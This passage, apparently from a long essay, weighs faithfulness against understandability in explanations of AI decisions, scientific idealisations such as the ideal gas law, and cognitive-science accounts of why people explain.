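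I think this reply is correct about the lathe operator, but labels only partly solve the problem. An applicant who heeds the label learns that the summary may not apply to them but still doesn't know why the lender refused them, and one who ignores it may still be deceived. Jacovi and Goldberg cite research in which even experts trusted explanations too much, so I doubt a short warning would work on everyone else.

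### Contesting the reasons behind a decision

People affected by a decision also need explanations to challenge it. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, points out that a decision can go wrong because of false data, missing information or bad reasoning. Someone who knows which data the program used can correct it. But a person may agree with every fact and still object to how the program combined them, and to make that objection they need to know its reasoning. An applicant who believes the lender refused them for living in Northside might collect evidence that Northside residents repay their loans. The lender could accept all of this evidence and still refuse them, because the formula does not use the district.

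Something similar may have happened with COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that approximated the tool's scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin argues that this did not follow, since a model that uses race can match the scores of a tool that does not. COMPAS could still be unfair if it ignored race, but its critics would need a different argument.

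Some philosophers think that a sufficiently accurate program needs no explanation. Alex London argues that doctors often use effective treatments without knowing why they work, and that choosing a less accurate program because it is easier to explain could leave diseases undiagnosed. Buijsman replies that people usually make the final decision, and they can decide badly even with an accurate program. In one experiment he cites, participants trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% with a program that was 86% accurate, because they usually kept their own answer when the program disagreed. In another, 181 professional recruiters did worse and put in less effort with an 85% accurate program than with a 75% accurate one.

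These results show that accuracy is not enough, but they are weaker evidence that explanations would help. Buijsman concedes that the explanation methods researchers have tested mostly made little difference to people's decisions. He suspects this is because the methods gave people little understanding of the programs, and he cites a few studies in which explanations designed for a particular task did help.

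Zerilli raises a more difficult objection in *Explaining machine learning decisions*. People already contest each other's decisions without a faithful account of what happened in anyone's brain. If a council bans tall buildings, residents need to know that it wanted to protect nearby recreational areas and believed the ban would do so, but they do not need scans of its members' brains. Zerilli thinks such an explanation is often enough to judge whether a decision was justified, provided it is brief and predicts the decision-maker's behaviour reasonably well. It can be highly idealised, and he sees no general reason to demand more from programs than from the people they replace.

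Zerilli's prediction requirement excludes many unfaithful explanations, such as the Northside explanation, which fails once applicants change address. But his standard is too low for some people who want to contest their own case. He mentions a risk assessment tool that uses 137 variables, although researchers could predict its results from just age and number of previous convictions. Suppose a defendant's score is too high because a clerk mistyped one of the other 135 answers. An explanation that cites age and convictions predicts the tool's scores well in general, but it would not help the defendant find the mistake. Such mistakes may be common. Rudin considers a form with 130 answers and a 1% error rate. If the errors are independent, the chance that a form contains at least one is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

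Buijsman thinks institutions need to be able to explain their final decisions, but that they can still use some programs they cannot explain, because a program can help with a decision without being the source of it. In one of his examples, a health insurer's program pays the claims it scores highly and sends the rest to employees, who evaluate them without its help. Anyone whose claim is refused can ask the employee for the reasons. Nisbett and Wilson's studies cast some doubt on whether the employee will report them correctly, but the claimant can at least ask further questions.

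### Sources that people can read

Another way to get faithful explanations is to build the source so that people can understand it. William Swartout and Johanna Moore took this approach with expert systems, whereas Wick and Thompson added a separate explainer. In *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems*, Neches, Swartout and Moore blamed poor explanations on designers' failure to record the knowledge and reasoning behind their systems. If a program contains a rule but not the designer's reason for it, the program can't adequately explain to a user why the rule makes sense. They proposed putting those reasons into the program.

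Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, set out a *fidelity* requirement. An explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning, so the system has to build it from the same knowledge it uses to solve problems. Programmers cannot write the explanations in advance, because later changes to the system might make them false.

One of Moore and Paris's systems advised programmers on how to improve their code, such as by replacing the command SETQ with SETF. To justify this recommendation, it looked up the goal, which was to make the code easier to maintain, and then the difference between the commands that mattered for that goal, which was that SETF works on more kinds of variable. It also kept a record of what the user knew and defined any unfamiliar term the explanation needed. The system could therefore adapt explanations to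 the audience without changing the reasons in them.

Explaining a program faithfully is harder when it learned its rules from data, because no designer chose them. Rudin proposes using models simple enough to be their own explanations. She argues that a separate explanation of a complicated model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model perfectly, people could use it instead of the model.

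Her main example is a model for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. A program called CORELS learned it from records in Broward County, Florida. The whole model is:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if they are aged 21 to 23 and have two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if they have more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
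4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from that county, this model was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Its predictions are also easy to contest. A 22-year-old whose record wrongly lists two previous offences instead of one can see that correcting the error would change the prediction.

CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules,

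where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if doing so reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is a hard computing problem, but CORELS solved it for the Florida data in under a minute.

Rudin makes her strongest claims about data with meaningful categories, such as age and number of offences. She accepts that complicated models have a large advantage with images, though she thinks researchers can make even these models partly readable without losing accuracy. Readable models can take more skill to build, and companies can earn more from secret ones. She therefore suggests banning unreadable models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists.

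Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a model is not readable just because its designers say so. Researchers once treated *attention*, a set of weights that some language programs assign to words, as a built-in explanation of which words mattered, but later studies cast doubt on this. Rudin's argument that separate explanations must be wrong also applies only to explanations that try to reproduce everything a model does. For example, "Your missed payments added 30 points to your score" can be completely true without reproducing the lender's formula.

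### Accounts that nobody can follow

The hardest objection to putting faithfulness first is that a complete and faithful account may be useless to everyone. Zerilli describes a neural network as a "mathematical glass box". Its owners can inspect every number and calculation in it, but there may be millions, and reading them would not show anyone why the network refused a particular loan. Craver accepts that some natural mechanisms are also too complicated for any one person to understand. He cites research by Mary Hegarty in which even simple machines with more than a handful of parts overwhelmed people. He holds that explanations of such mechanisms exist whether or not anyone can grasp them, which is consistent but does not help someone who asked for an explanation.

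The usual reply is that a faithful explanation does not have to be complete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver agrees that a complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists have legitimate reasons to omit details. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness in order to say when an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task or kind of case.

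Even people who put faithfulness first have to consider the audience as well as the source when they decide what to leave out. The lender's formula uses all twelve inputs, but an applicant mainly needs to know about the ones they can change, while a regulator needs to know about any that the law forbids.

But leaving things out does not always work. The psychologist David Marr, whom Zerilli discusses, thought that some phenomena depend on many simultaneous processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description". If a decision results from thousands of small influences that change one another's effects, a true statement about three of them may explain almost nothing. A short statement that seems to explain more will probably be partly false.

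Someone who puts faithfulness first can answer that such a decision has no short explanation, and that courts and banks should use a simpler source when the stakes are high. This is close to Rudin's advice, and it is reasonable when a simpler source would produce equally good decisions. But nobody can replace the weather, the brain or an economy with a simpler version. People who want to understand them may have to choose between a faithful account they cannot follow and a simpler one that is partly false.

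## The case that some inaccuracy improves understanding

An economy is too complicated for anyone to follow in full, so economists study simplified models of it. These models contain claims that economists know to be false, such as that buyers always work out correctly what is best for them. Reiss (2012), in *The explanation paradox*, points out that people commonly believe three things about such models that cannot all be true:

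1. Economic models are false.
2. Economic models nevertheless explain things.
3. Only true accounts explain.

In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods, two kinds of household start out mixed together on a grid. A household moves if too few of its neighbours, say less than a third, are of its own kind. After enough moves, the grid usually separates into large blocks of one kind or the other, even though every household would have been content in a mixed area. The model reduces a city to a grid and leaves out rents, schools and discrimination, yet many people who see it feel they have learned something about why cities are segregated.

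Each of the three claims has its critics. Mäki (2013), in *On a paradox of truth, or how not to obscure the issue*, questions the first because he thinks a model that explains may only appear false. For example, one could read Schelling's model as a true claim about what mild preferences tend to produce by themselves, rather than as a false description of a city. Alexandrova and Northcott (2013), in *It's just a feeling*, reject the second and think people should distrust their intuition that economic models explain. On this view, Schelling's chessboard may give people only a sense of understanding. Sugden (2013), in *How fictional accounts can explain*, rejects the third, which Hempel and Craver defend. He treats models as fictions about "credible worlds" that explain real events by resembling them. Reiss thinks none of these solutions works.

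People who believe that inaccuracy can improve understanding side with Sugden. But Schelling's model is hard to argue from, because a real city may be segregated for other reasons. Saatsi (2022), in *Explanatory Power*, accepts that the model shows how segregation could arise, but thinks it is wrong to call it a powerful explanation of actual segregation. Philosophers have therefore argued mostly about gases, whose behaviour physicists understand well.

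### What physicists falsely assume about gases

The *ideal gas law* connects a gas's pressure P and volume V with the number of its molecules N and its temperature T, measured from absolute zero:

PV = NkT,

where k is a constant. If the temperature stays the same, halving the pressure doubles the volume. A scuba diver ten metres down breathes air at about twice the pressure at the surface. If she fills her lungs there and holds her breath on the way up, the air will need twice the space and may tear them. Anyone who understands the law can see why instructors tell divers never to do this.

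The law itself doesn't describe molecules, apart from their number. Doyle, Egan and colleagues, in *Non-Factive Understanding*, stress that the obvious falsehood comes in when physicists explain why gases obey the law. The explanation goes roughly like this:

1. Add up all the states the gas could be in, giving more weight to the more probable ones. The total is Z = Σ e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy of each state.
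2. Assume that the molecules do not affect one another. The number of places where each molecule can be is then proportional to V, whatever the others do. For two molecules, the number of combinations is proportional to V × V, and for N molecules to V^N. So Z is V^N multiplied by terms that do not depend on the volume.
3. Take the logarithm, which gives ln Z = N ln V plus terms that do not depend on the volume.
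4. The pressure is kT times the rate at which ln Z changes with volume. That rate is N/V, so P = NkT/V, which is the ideal gas law.

The assumption that molecules do not affect one another is false, because molecules attract each other at short distances and a molecule in ordinary air collides with others billions of times a second. Doyle and colleagues add that the assumption conflicts with the rest of the explanation, because a gas needs some interaction between its molecules to settle at one temperature and pressure.

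The ideal gas law fails when a gas is very dense or very cold. Some scuba tanks hold air at 300 atmospheres. At that pressure the molecules take up a noticeable share of the space, and the tank holds about a tenth less air than the law predicts. At about −200 °C and ordinary pressure, air turns into a liquid, which can happen only because its molecules attract one another.

Physicists have more accurate equations. The van der Waals equation allows for the attraction between molecules and for their size. The *virial equation* can be as accurate as anyone likes:

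PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

Here B corrects for interactions between pairs of molecules, C for groups of three, and so on. The corrections total about 0.1% or less for the air in the diver's lungs and about 11% for the air in the tank.

### Why a falsehood might help

The virial equation is more accurate, but physicists still teach the simpler explanation because, according to the philosopher Catherine Elgin, it gives people a better understanding of many gases. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022), she argues that some falsehoods are "felicitous", meaning that they help people see something true that the full facts would hide.

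She explains how they do this by starting with the idea of a sample. A paint card shows customers a colour, and they know to ignore its size and shape. In the same way, a model draws attention to some features of its subject and away from others. Diagrams of the Earth's path around the sun usually show a long, flattened oval, although the real path is almost a circle. The exaggeration lets viewers see that the path is an ellipse, and those who know how to read the diagram don't draw conclusions about how flat the real path is.

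Elgin thinks extra accuracy can do harm, because people assume that whatever a speaker mentions must matter. If an instructor taught divers the virial equation, they would probably wonder what the correction terms were for, even if she told them to ignore everything after the first term. Detail can also hide what different cases have in common. One pair of equations describes how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall together, both for foxes and rabbits and for cheetahs and gazelles. Separate, more detailed accounts of how each species breeds would make the shared pattern harder to see.

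This example supports leaving things out more than it supports saying false things, and even Hempel could accept an explanation that omits the breeding habits of rabbits. Elgin has better examples of falsehoods that help explain something. Biologists who want to know how natural selection alone would change a species often treat its population as infinite, because in any finite population chance also affects which genes spread. They can't leave out the population's size, because the calculation needs one. Similarly, Doyle and colleagues point out that physicists explaining how gases behave cannot get past the first step if they drop the assumption about interactions without replacing it.

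The philosopher Angela Potochnik argues that science depends on idealisations because nature is complicated and human minds are limited. She thinks scientists often want to understand causal patterns, regularities that hold within limits and may have exceptions. One of her examples, which Elgin discusses, is water dripping from a tap. Just before a drop breaks off, physicists can treat the thinning thread of water as a line with no width and ignore gravity, although gravity is still acting. The equations then become simple enough to solve, and they show why drops of many different liquids have the same shape when they break off.

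Elgin thinks Potochnik puts too much weight on human limits. Someone who could calculate the full motion of every drop might still not notice that the drops shared a shape, or that gravity played no part in that shape. In *Models in Scientific Understanding*, Elgin says that "even an omniscient God" would do well to use idealised models. That is hard to believe, since an omniscient being would presumably already know about the shared shape. But Elgin's and Potochnik's arguments give human audiences the same reason to use idealisations.

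The philosopher Henk de Regt makes the audience part of the definition of understanding. He argues that people understand an event scientifically only if they can explain it with a theory that is *intelligible*, meaning that its users have the skills to work with it. Two people can therefore know the same theory and facts while only one understands the event. The explanation must also fit what they observe and be free of contradictions, so a theory that people find easy is not enough. The ideal gas explanation may not meet his demand for consistency if Doyle and colleagues are right that it contains a conflict.

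Saatsi describes a case that fits de Regt's view well. Physicists have an exact mathematical solution for how light scatters from a perfectly round raindrop. It contains the answer to every question about an idealised rainbow, but the answers are hard to see in the mathematics. To understand the scattering, physicists developed an approximate method that is easier to follow. Its main developer, Herch Nussenzveig, quoted the physicist Eugene Wigner, who said it was nice that the computer understood a problem, "but I would like to understand it too".

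### Whether the falsehood really says something true

The philosopher Michael Strevens offers defenders of truth a good reply. He thinks physicists who set the forces between molecules to zero should be interpreted as claiming that long-range forces make no difference to whether the gas approximately obeys the law, not that there are no forces. That claim is true of the air in the diver's lungs. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes this as the standard way to justify idealisations, on the grounds that they do no harm because they distort only details irrelevant to the question.

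Strevens and Elgin agree that the forces are irrelevant to the diver, but they disagree about what she has understood. Strevens thinks she has understood a true explanation, which includes the fact that the forces don't matter, and that the false sentence is only a convenient way to express it. He can therefore keep the rule that only true accounts explain. Elgin also thinks that the facts must constrain the model and that it must help its users discover truths. But Elgin counts the false model itself as part of what the diver understands. The diver *accepts* the model, which means she reasons from it without having to believe it, and Elgin does not require her to translate it into something true first.

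Strevens's translation works only if scientists can separate the parts of a model that matter from the parts that are false. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* argues that they cannot do this with many of the best scientific models. Liquid helium may be an example. Physicists sometimes treat it as a gas whose particles do not interact, which is false, since it is a liquid. According to Doyle and colleagues, this model predicts that helium will change into an unusual state at 3.3 degrees above absolute zero. Helium does change into a liquid that flows without friction, but at 2.17 degrees. The prediction is about 50% too high, so the interactions make a difference to the temperature. Strevens could answer that they make no difference to whether the change happens at all, but physicists would have to show that separately.

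Another reply to Elgin is that the assumption that gas molecules don't interact is close enough to the truth, just as "it's three o'clock" is close enough at one minute past. Doyle and colleagues object that no small correction would make the assumption true, because more than a few of the molecules interact. This objection seems hasty for the air in the diver's lungs, where molecules are too far apart most of the time for the forces between them to matter much, but it is more convincing for helium.

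Doyle and colleagues count a falsehood as only a stopgap if replacing it with something more accurate would improve understanding. Copernicus's belief that the planets moved in circles was a stopgap by this test, because it gave him some understanding of their motion but Kepler's ellipses gave people more.

The assumption about gases does better on this test. Physicists can also derive the ideal gas law from the virial equation by letting the corrections shrink to zero as the gas gets thinner. This derivation explains why interactions between molecules don't matter in a thin gas, although the simpler explanation makes it more vivid that they don't. The virial derivation is also harder to calculate and has its own idealisation, since it assumes infinitely many molecules in an infinite volume. Doyle and colleagues call the result mixed. A tie is enough to show that more accuracy does not always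 bring more understanding, but it doesn't support Elgin's stronger claim that the falsehood can be better than the truth.

Other philosophers accept that falsehoods are useful but deny that we can learn anything about understanding from this. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, argue that idealisations, insofar as they are false, have only value unrelated to knowledge. A comfortable chair has this kind of value for a student, since it may help her finish a physics book but isn't part of what she understands about physics.

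Kareem Khalifa also worked on the paper with Doyle. That paper defends the idea that falsehoods provide understanding, but it treats them as a means to an end, and argues that the end may still be true belief. For example, an idealisation is useful for showing that something is irrelevant only if it really is irrelevant.

Insa Lawler separates the process of reaching an understanding from its content. Scientists may use falsehoods in the process, but only the truths they extract belong to the content. Ross (2023), in *The truth about better understanding?*, likewise argues that a theory on which understanding must be true can account for useful idealisations. Biologists model how crows drop shellfish to break them open. They can learn from the model that natural selection favours crows that get the most energy for their effort, without believing its assumption that crows always fly horizontally.

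Lawler's distinction works well for expert audiences, who know which parts to discard. But it may be too strict about the content. Saatsi objects that Newton surely understood something about the tides, even though parts of his account were false. He suggests that the amount of true information in an explanation limits how much anyone can understand from it, but falsehoods can help people reach that limit.

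### When nobody knows which parts are false

These arguments all depend on knowing which parts of an explanation are false. Taylor (2023), in *Afactivism about understanding cognition*, argues that the difficulty of knowing this is a serious problem in cognitive science. Psychologists often explain a judgement by saying that the mind holds degrees of belief and adjusts them by the rules of probability. They broadly agree that this explanation is idealised, because it ignores how the brain carries out the calculation. But researchers disagree about whether the brain actually represents degrees of belief or whether these representations are also part of the idealisation.

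Strevens would need to know whether the representations are real before he could say what true claim the explanation makes, and Lawler would need to know before deciding which truths to extract from it. Elgin's supporters would need to know too, because they cannot show that a falsehood helps without showing that it is false. Taylor concludes that nobody has yet made a *naturalistic* case, one based on the science itself, that the truth or falsity of an explanation in cognitive science affects whether it provides understanding. Agreement about gases doesn't settle the question for cognitive science, because different sciences may work differently.

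Taylor proposes that, for now, an explanation in cognitive science provides understanding if and only if people accept it, whether or not it is true. Accepting it means committing to work with it for some purpose, such as predicting or controlling behaviour, and not just feeling that one has understood.

Taylor's criticism of the other views is stronger than this proposal. If detectives cannot tell which of two witnesses is lying, they shouldn't conclude that lying makes no difference to their case. Acceptance can also be a poor guide. In the nineteenth century, many people accepted phrenology, which explained character by the shape of the skull, and some employers used it to choose staff. Taylor could reply that acceptance has to be rational and that phrenology served its purposes badly. But it predicted badly because the shape of the skull has almost nothing to do with character, so the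 facts still matter.

### Trading accuracy for ease

In 2010, Petri Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski set out five dimensions on which one explanation can be better than another, starting from Ylikoski's view that understanding is the ability to answer what-if questions. Knowles and Saatsi use several of these dimensions in *Mathematics and Explanatory Generality* (2019) and illustrate two of them with the tides. The other examples here are invented.

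| Dimension | What it measures | Example from the tides |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensitivity | How much can change before the explanation fails | Newton's explanation would still work if the moon were heavier |
| Precision | How narrowly it specifies what happened | It covers why the water rose four metres and not three |
| Factual accuracy | How closely it matches the facts | It includes the pull of the sun as well as the moon |
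| Degree of integration | How well it connects with other theories | Linking the tides to a general mathematics of waves let people answer new questions about local tides |
| Cognitive salience | How easily people can follow and use it | Students can picture the moon pulling on the sea |

Ylikoski and Kuorikoski think these dimensions often conflict. Suppose the diver wonders what would happen if she held her breath on the way up from 30 metres, where the pressure is about four times that at the surface. She can use the ideal gas law to work out in her head that the air would need four times the space. With the virial equation, she would have to look up the corrections for air at body temperature and then solve an equation in which the volume appears several times. Her answer would change by about a tenth of a percent. The ideal gas law therefore gives her an explanation with much more cognitive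 salience and only slightly less factual accuracy.

If understanding is the ability to answer such questions, most divers will understand more with the less accurate equation. This is the best argument that some inaccuracy improves understanding, because it doesn't rely on how clear an explanation feels.

### Telling a helpful falsehood from a misleading one

Some falsehoods don't improve understanding at all. Craver imagines a professor who taught that black holes produce nerve impulses. The professor could have called this claim an idealisation, so a defence of useful inaccuracy has to explain why it is worse than the assumption that gas molecules never interact.

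One way to test whether a falsehood matters is to correct it and see whether the answer to the audience's question changes. If the professor's students replaced the black holes with sodium and potassium, they would give very different answers about what happens when a drug stops sodium from entering a nerve cell. If the diver corrected her assumption about molecules, her answer about her lungs would hardly change.

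Whether a falsehood improves understanding also depends on the question. The same diver would overestimate the air in a 300-atmosphere tank by about 11%, which could matter a great deal on a long dive. Elgin makes a similar point about car buyers. Economists can treat buyers as perfectly rational when explaining total sales, because individual quirks tend to cancel out. A psychologist who wants to know why teenage boys like flashy cars can't do the same, because she would be assuming away what she is studying.

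A falsehood can also be harmless without being helpful. If an instructor added that air molecules are blue, the diver's calculations would come out the same, but she would understand no more than before. A helpful falsehood must reliably make the right answers easier for its audience to reach than the truth would. An astrologer's chart might happen to give the right answer to one question, but there would be no reason to expect it to do so for the next.

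The audience also needs to know when the falsehood stops being useful. Physicists know not to use the ideal gas law for liquid air, but beginners may not. So an idealisation that is safe in a physics journal can mislead students unless the teacher explains its limits.

The simple explanation that the lender refuses people whose debt is above 40% of their income passes this test only in part. The false cutoff does little harm to applicants deciding what to change, but it would mislead anyone who took it as a promise of approval below 40%. The Northside explanation fails even for applicants deciding what to change. So people who defend simplified explanations of programs as idealisations, as the philosopher Will Fleisher does, still have to say which questions each simplification can safely be used to answer.

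Physicists can use this test because they have the virial equation to compare the ideal gas law with. Economists have no complete account of a city to compare with Schelling's model, but they can change its false assumptions one at a time and see whether the segregated blocks still form. For example, they can replace the chessboard with a real street map or add rents. If the blocks still form on the street map, the chessboard was harmless for showing what mild preferences can do. This would not show that mild preferences caused the segregation of any particular city, because discriminatory laws or landlords could have produced the same pattern.

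## How theories in cognitive science weigh the two criteria

Whether a falsehood in a model does harm depends on what people use the model for. Cognitive scientists study that use by asking what people gain from giving and receiving explanations. Their answers differ in how much weight they give to accuracy and understandability.

### Explaining in order to learn

In Edge's *Learning By Thinking*, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo asks why people spend so much time explaining things that have already happened, such as why a friend was upset. Their reasons for doing this are less obvious than their reasons for wanting to predict or control events.

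Tania Lombrozo takes a functional approach. In the Preposterous Universe interview *Tania Lombrozo on What Explanations Are*, she suggests asking what explanations do for people before trying to define them. She says that looking for explanations helps people discover and confirm theories, which they can later use to predict and control things. For example, someone who works out that a friend was upset because nobody invited her to dinner can predict how she will feel if it happens again, and can invite her next time.

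On this account, accuracy matters because false beliefs usually lead to bad predictions. If the friend was actually upset about her job, a dinner invitation won't solve the problem. But the benefit comes from the habit of explaining, so a particular explanation can be false and still worth having. A wrong guess about the dinner may start the conversation in which the friend mentions her job. Understandability matters because people have to apply what they learn to new cases. A complete record of the friend's day might contain the answer without helping anyone decide what to do next week.

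*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) describes an experiment by Lombrozo and two colleagues. Some participants worked out what caused certain organisms' traits, others sorted the organisms into groups, and others said what the traits were for. Participants preferred the kind of explanation that suited their task. This fits the account that people treat explanations as tools, although their preferences don't show that the explanations helped them with the tasks.

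Explanations can feel valuable in themselves even if their main benefit comes later. Lombrozo also suggests that this pleasant feeling could encourage people to keep explaining things, just as hunger encourages them to eat. The feeling can still mislead them, as the illusion of explanatory depth shows.

### Explaining as conversation

People can learn by explaining things to themselves, but the social psychologist Denis Hilton concentrates on explaining things to others. He divides this into two stages. The speaker first works out what caused an event, and then tells someone else in a way that fills a gap in that person's knowledge. Hilton argues that the second stage is a conversation and should follow the rules that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed for cooperative conversation:

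1. *Quality*: do not say what you believe to be false or have too little evidence for.
2. *Quantity*: give as much information as the listener needs, and no more.
3. *Relation*: be relevant.
4. *Manner*: be clear, brief and orderly.

The first rule concerns accuracy and the fourth concerns ease of understanding. The other two help speakers choose between explanations that are equally true. For example, the space shuttle Challenger could not have exploded without oxygen in the atmosphere, but listeners already take the oxygen for granted. The faulty seal is therefore a better explanation, even for someone who is less certain of it.

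Speakers seem to adapt their explanations to what their listener already knows. In an experiment by Ben Slugoski and colleagues, participants read a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight. They then explained the assault to someone who already knew either about George himself or about the circumstances of the fight. Participants tended to pick an unusual cause that they thought their listener didn't know about.

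Adding true information can also make an explanation worse. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) point out that explaining something a listener already understands may make them doubt that they understand it. In an experiment by Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger, participants predicted a student's grades from his weekly study hours. When they were also given irrelevant facts about the student, the study hours influenced their predictions less.

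A speaker can follow Grice's first rule and still say something false. Doctors who blamed ulcers on stress followed it, because they believed what they said and had some evidence for it, but they were wrong. Grice also accepted that cooperative speakers sometimes break a rule openly to suggest something else. For example, a guest who is asked about the food at a party might reply that it was certainly healthy, implying that it didn't taste good. Strevens reads idealisations similarly, as false sentences that express something true.

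Listeners can also draw false inferences when they trust the speaker. David Dodd and Jeffrey Bradshaw gave participants accounts that presupposed some false details about a car accident. Participants tended to remember these details as facts if the account came from a neutral bystander, but not if it came from the driver. So a speaker who cares about accuracy has to consider both what the explanation states and what the audience will infer from it.

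Miller draws on a survey of more than 250 publications to combine Hilton's work with findings from philosophy and psychology. He concludes that explanations are social in Hilton's sense, and that people expect one or two causes, not a complete list. Like van Fraassen, he holds that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. A program that labels a picture as a fly rather than a beetle should therefore mention a difference between the two, such as the number of eyes, instead of the six legs they share.

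Miller's other main finding is that people want causes more than statistics. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam won't be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%. She wants to know what she did wrong, or at least why the whole class did badly.

Miller calls truth necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. In a footnote, however, he counts a fact as meeting this condition if it is true *or* if the audience considers it likely. The Northside explanation could therefore meet the condition if an applicant found it convincing, which makes the condition closer to plausibility than to truth.

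His advice to designers also depends on what they want. If they want a program to report the most likely causes, he recommends using simplicity, generality and fit with the audience's beliefs to choose among those causes. If they want users to trust the program, he thinks these qualities may matter as much as likelihood, or more. Herman's objection applies here, since people could trust a program merely because its explanations match their existing beliefs.

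### Gist and exact detail

Under Grice's rule of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the listener needs, but the rule doesn't specify how precise that information should be. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) approaches that question through *fuzzy-trace theory*, a theory of memory and judgement developed by the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd. According to this theory, people store several versions of a message at once. The *verbatim* version contains the exact words or numbers, while a *gist* contains what the message means to them. When people make a decision, they prefer the least precise version that still distinguishes between their options.

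Getting the gist of a figure can take more knowledge than reading it. Broniatowski gives the example of programs that sort online accounts into malicious and harmless ones. Suppose each group makes up half of the accounts. A computer scientist would say that a program with 52.4% accuracy has essentially no accuracy, because guessing would get about 50%. A program with 26.7% accuracy looks worse, but an expert would notice that reversing all its answers would make it right 73.3% of the time, so it has learned something useful.

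The distinction between precision and accuracy is useful because people can easily confuse the two. "Your debts are high for your income" is less precise than "the lender refuses people whose debt is above 40% of their income". But the first may be true of an applicant, while the second is false because the lender's formula has no such cutoff. In cases like this, a vaguer explanation can be both easier to understand and more accurate.

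In Broniatowski's medical example, a program uses a patient's symptoms to estimate that the probability of a bacterial infection is between 5% and 10%, and recommends against antibiotics. Broniatowski uses the word "explanation" only for an account of how the program reached this result, including the weight it gave each symptom. He calls the meaning of the result for the doctor an "interpretation", which here is that antibiotics are very unlikely to help, may have unpleasant side effects, and could harm other people by encouraging resistance. He thinks explanations mostly suit people who need to fix the program, while interpretations suit people who need to make a decision.

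These reasons may be true, but they are not faithful to the program, which added up symptoms and did not account for side effects or resistance. They justify the result without showing how the program reached it, as did the textbook reasons that Kühn and Birk's program gave lathe operators.

The gist also depends on what the listener cares about. Broniatowski accepts that a doctor with a very sick patient might reasonably see 5% to 10% as a real chance of infection and prescribe antibiotics just in case. But if the program showed only that antibiotics were very unlikely to help, it would make part of that judgement for her. He also reports that people with more mathematical ability find precise figures easier to use, so no single level of detail is best for everyone.

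### How an explanation changes beliefs

In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) try to predict exactly what people will conclude from an explanation. They study programs that label photographs. Each explanation is a map highlighting the parts of the photograph that influenced the label.

According to their theory, people initially expect a program to choose the label they would choose themselves. When they see the map, they compare it with the map they would have drawn to justify each possible label. The more closely it matches the map for a label, the more strongly they believe the program chose that label.

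Yang and colleagues describe this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs in response to evidence. If x is the photograph, e is the map and c is a possible label, then

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) × P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) × P(c′ | x).

P(c | x) is how likely people think label c is before they see the map. The term p(e | c, x), called the *likelihood*, is how strongly the map supports that label. The sum on the bottom adds up the same product for every possible label c′, so that the final probabilities total 1. The likelihood depends on s, the similarity between the map and the one people would have drawn:

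p(e | c, x) = λ × exp(−λ(1 − s)).

Here λ is a number that controls how quickly the support falls as the maps become less similar.

Suppose a photograph shows a teapot next to a candle, and people know that the program chose one of those two labels. Before seeing a map, they think there is an 80% chance that it chose "teapot". The map then highlights mostly the candle. If λ is 3, the calculation might go like this:

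| Label | Belief before | Similarity s | exp(−3(1 − s)) | Belief before × support | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teapot | 80% | 0.2 | 0.091 | 0.073 | 33% |
| Candle | 20% | 0.9 | 0.741 | 0.148 | 67% |

The table leaves out the λ at the front of the formula because it is the same for both labels and cancels out. The last column divides each product by their total, 0.221.

If the program chose "candle", the map succeeded, because it raised people's belief in the right answer from 20% to 67%. But if the program chose "teapot" because it had learned from photographs in which teapots often stood near candles, the same map would be faithful even though it lowered people's belief in the right answer from 80% to 33%.

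Yang and colleagues measure success by "fidelity", which they define as the probability that a person correctly predicts the program's label. This measures the accuracy of the person's final beliefs, but the formula has no term for whether the map is faithful. If the program chose "candle", a designer's hand-drawn map would be just as successful as a faithful map that looked the same.

The researchers tested the theory on 89 photographs, 59 of which the program had labelled wrongly. Participants had to say which of two labels the program had chosen; 46 of them saw the maps and 41 did not. Those who saw no maps picked the correct label for the photograph 73% of the time, which suggests that they expected the program to see what they saw. To calculate the likelihoods, the researchers asked other people to mark the parts of each photograph they thought were important.

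The theory predicted quite well which photographs people would find easy or hard. The rank correlation between its predictions and participants' success was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. The maps raised participants' success by about 14 percentage points when the program was wrong, but lowered it by about 3 points when the program was right. For 33 of the 89 photographs, the maps made participants' predictions worse.

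The average improvement was 8 points, but the researchers had deliberately chosen many photographs that the program got wrong. If the program had been right 90% of the time and the maps' effects had stayed the same, the average change would have been 0.1 × 14 − 0.9 × 3 = −1.3 points. This estimate is rough because the 3-point drop is small enough to be uncertain. But it suggests that people can do worse with an explanation than without one, even when the theory correctly predicts how they will interpret it.

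### Judging an explanation by what it communicates

In Yang and colleagues' theory, people compare an explanation with the one they would have given, but they don't ask why the speaker chose to say one thing and not another. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) adds this reasoning about the speaker's choice, which puts Hilton's idea of explanation as conversation into mathematical form.

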